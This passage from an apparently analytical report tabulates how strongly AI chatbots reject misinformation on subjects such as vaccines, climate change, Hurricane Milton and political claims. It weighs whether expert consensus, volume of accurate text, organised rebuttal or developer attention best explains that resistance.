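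| Subject | Strong expert consensus | Large volume of sound text | Organised rebuttal | Attention from developers | Resistance in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| HIV denialism | Yes | Yes | Some | Unknown | Not tested |
| Cancer | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Fairly strong |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably strong, little evidence |
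| 9/11 and chemtrails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Strong |
| Hurricane Milton | Yes | On weather, yes | Only recent | Unknown | Strong |
| Kennedy assassination | Weaker | Yes, with much speculation | Yes | Probably little | Weak |
| Nutrition | Often weak | Mixed with poor advice | Patchy | Unknown | Weak |
| Political claims | Rarely | Often little per claim | Yes | Some | Weak |
| Propaganda in data voids | Rarely | No | Little | Unknown | Mixed |

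These studies isolate organised rebuttal better than they isolate the other conditions. Models judged political claims poorly even though rebuttals existed, and chatbots rejected the Hurricane Milton theory when fact-checkers had only just begun to answer it. Rebuttals of a particular claim therefore seem to be neither enough nor always necessary for models to reject it. The Hurricane Milton evidence is less certain than the evidence on political claims, because some chatbots could search the web and rebuttals of older weather-control theories already existed.

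The evidence can't separate the effect of expert consensus from the effect of the volume of accurate text. Where experts agree, they tend to write a lot that says the same thing, so vaccines, climate change and most of cancer medicine have both. Results on the Kennedy assassination and nutrition hint that consensus matters more than the total amount of writing, but nobody has counted how much of that writing is accurate. The effect of developers' attention is also hard to isolate. Grok's two modes suggest that a developer can weaken resistance with instructions alone, but companies rarely disclose which subjects they train their models to handle carefully, and they are likely to choose well-known ones.

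One hypothesis that fits the table is that consensus backed by plenty of sound text matters most, followed by developers' attention and then organised rebuttal. This order could easily be wrong, because several of the table's rows rest on a single study and the studies used different models and definitions of failure. HIV denialism would be a useful test. There is a strong consensus against it and a large medical literature, but there are fewer organised rebuttals of it than of the autism myth. Under this hypothesis, chatbots should reject both about equally well when users ask plainly. If they rejected the autism myth but were less consistent in rejecting the claim that HIV is a harmless passenger virus, rebuttals or developers' attention would probably matter more than the hypothesis suggests.
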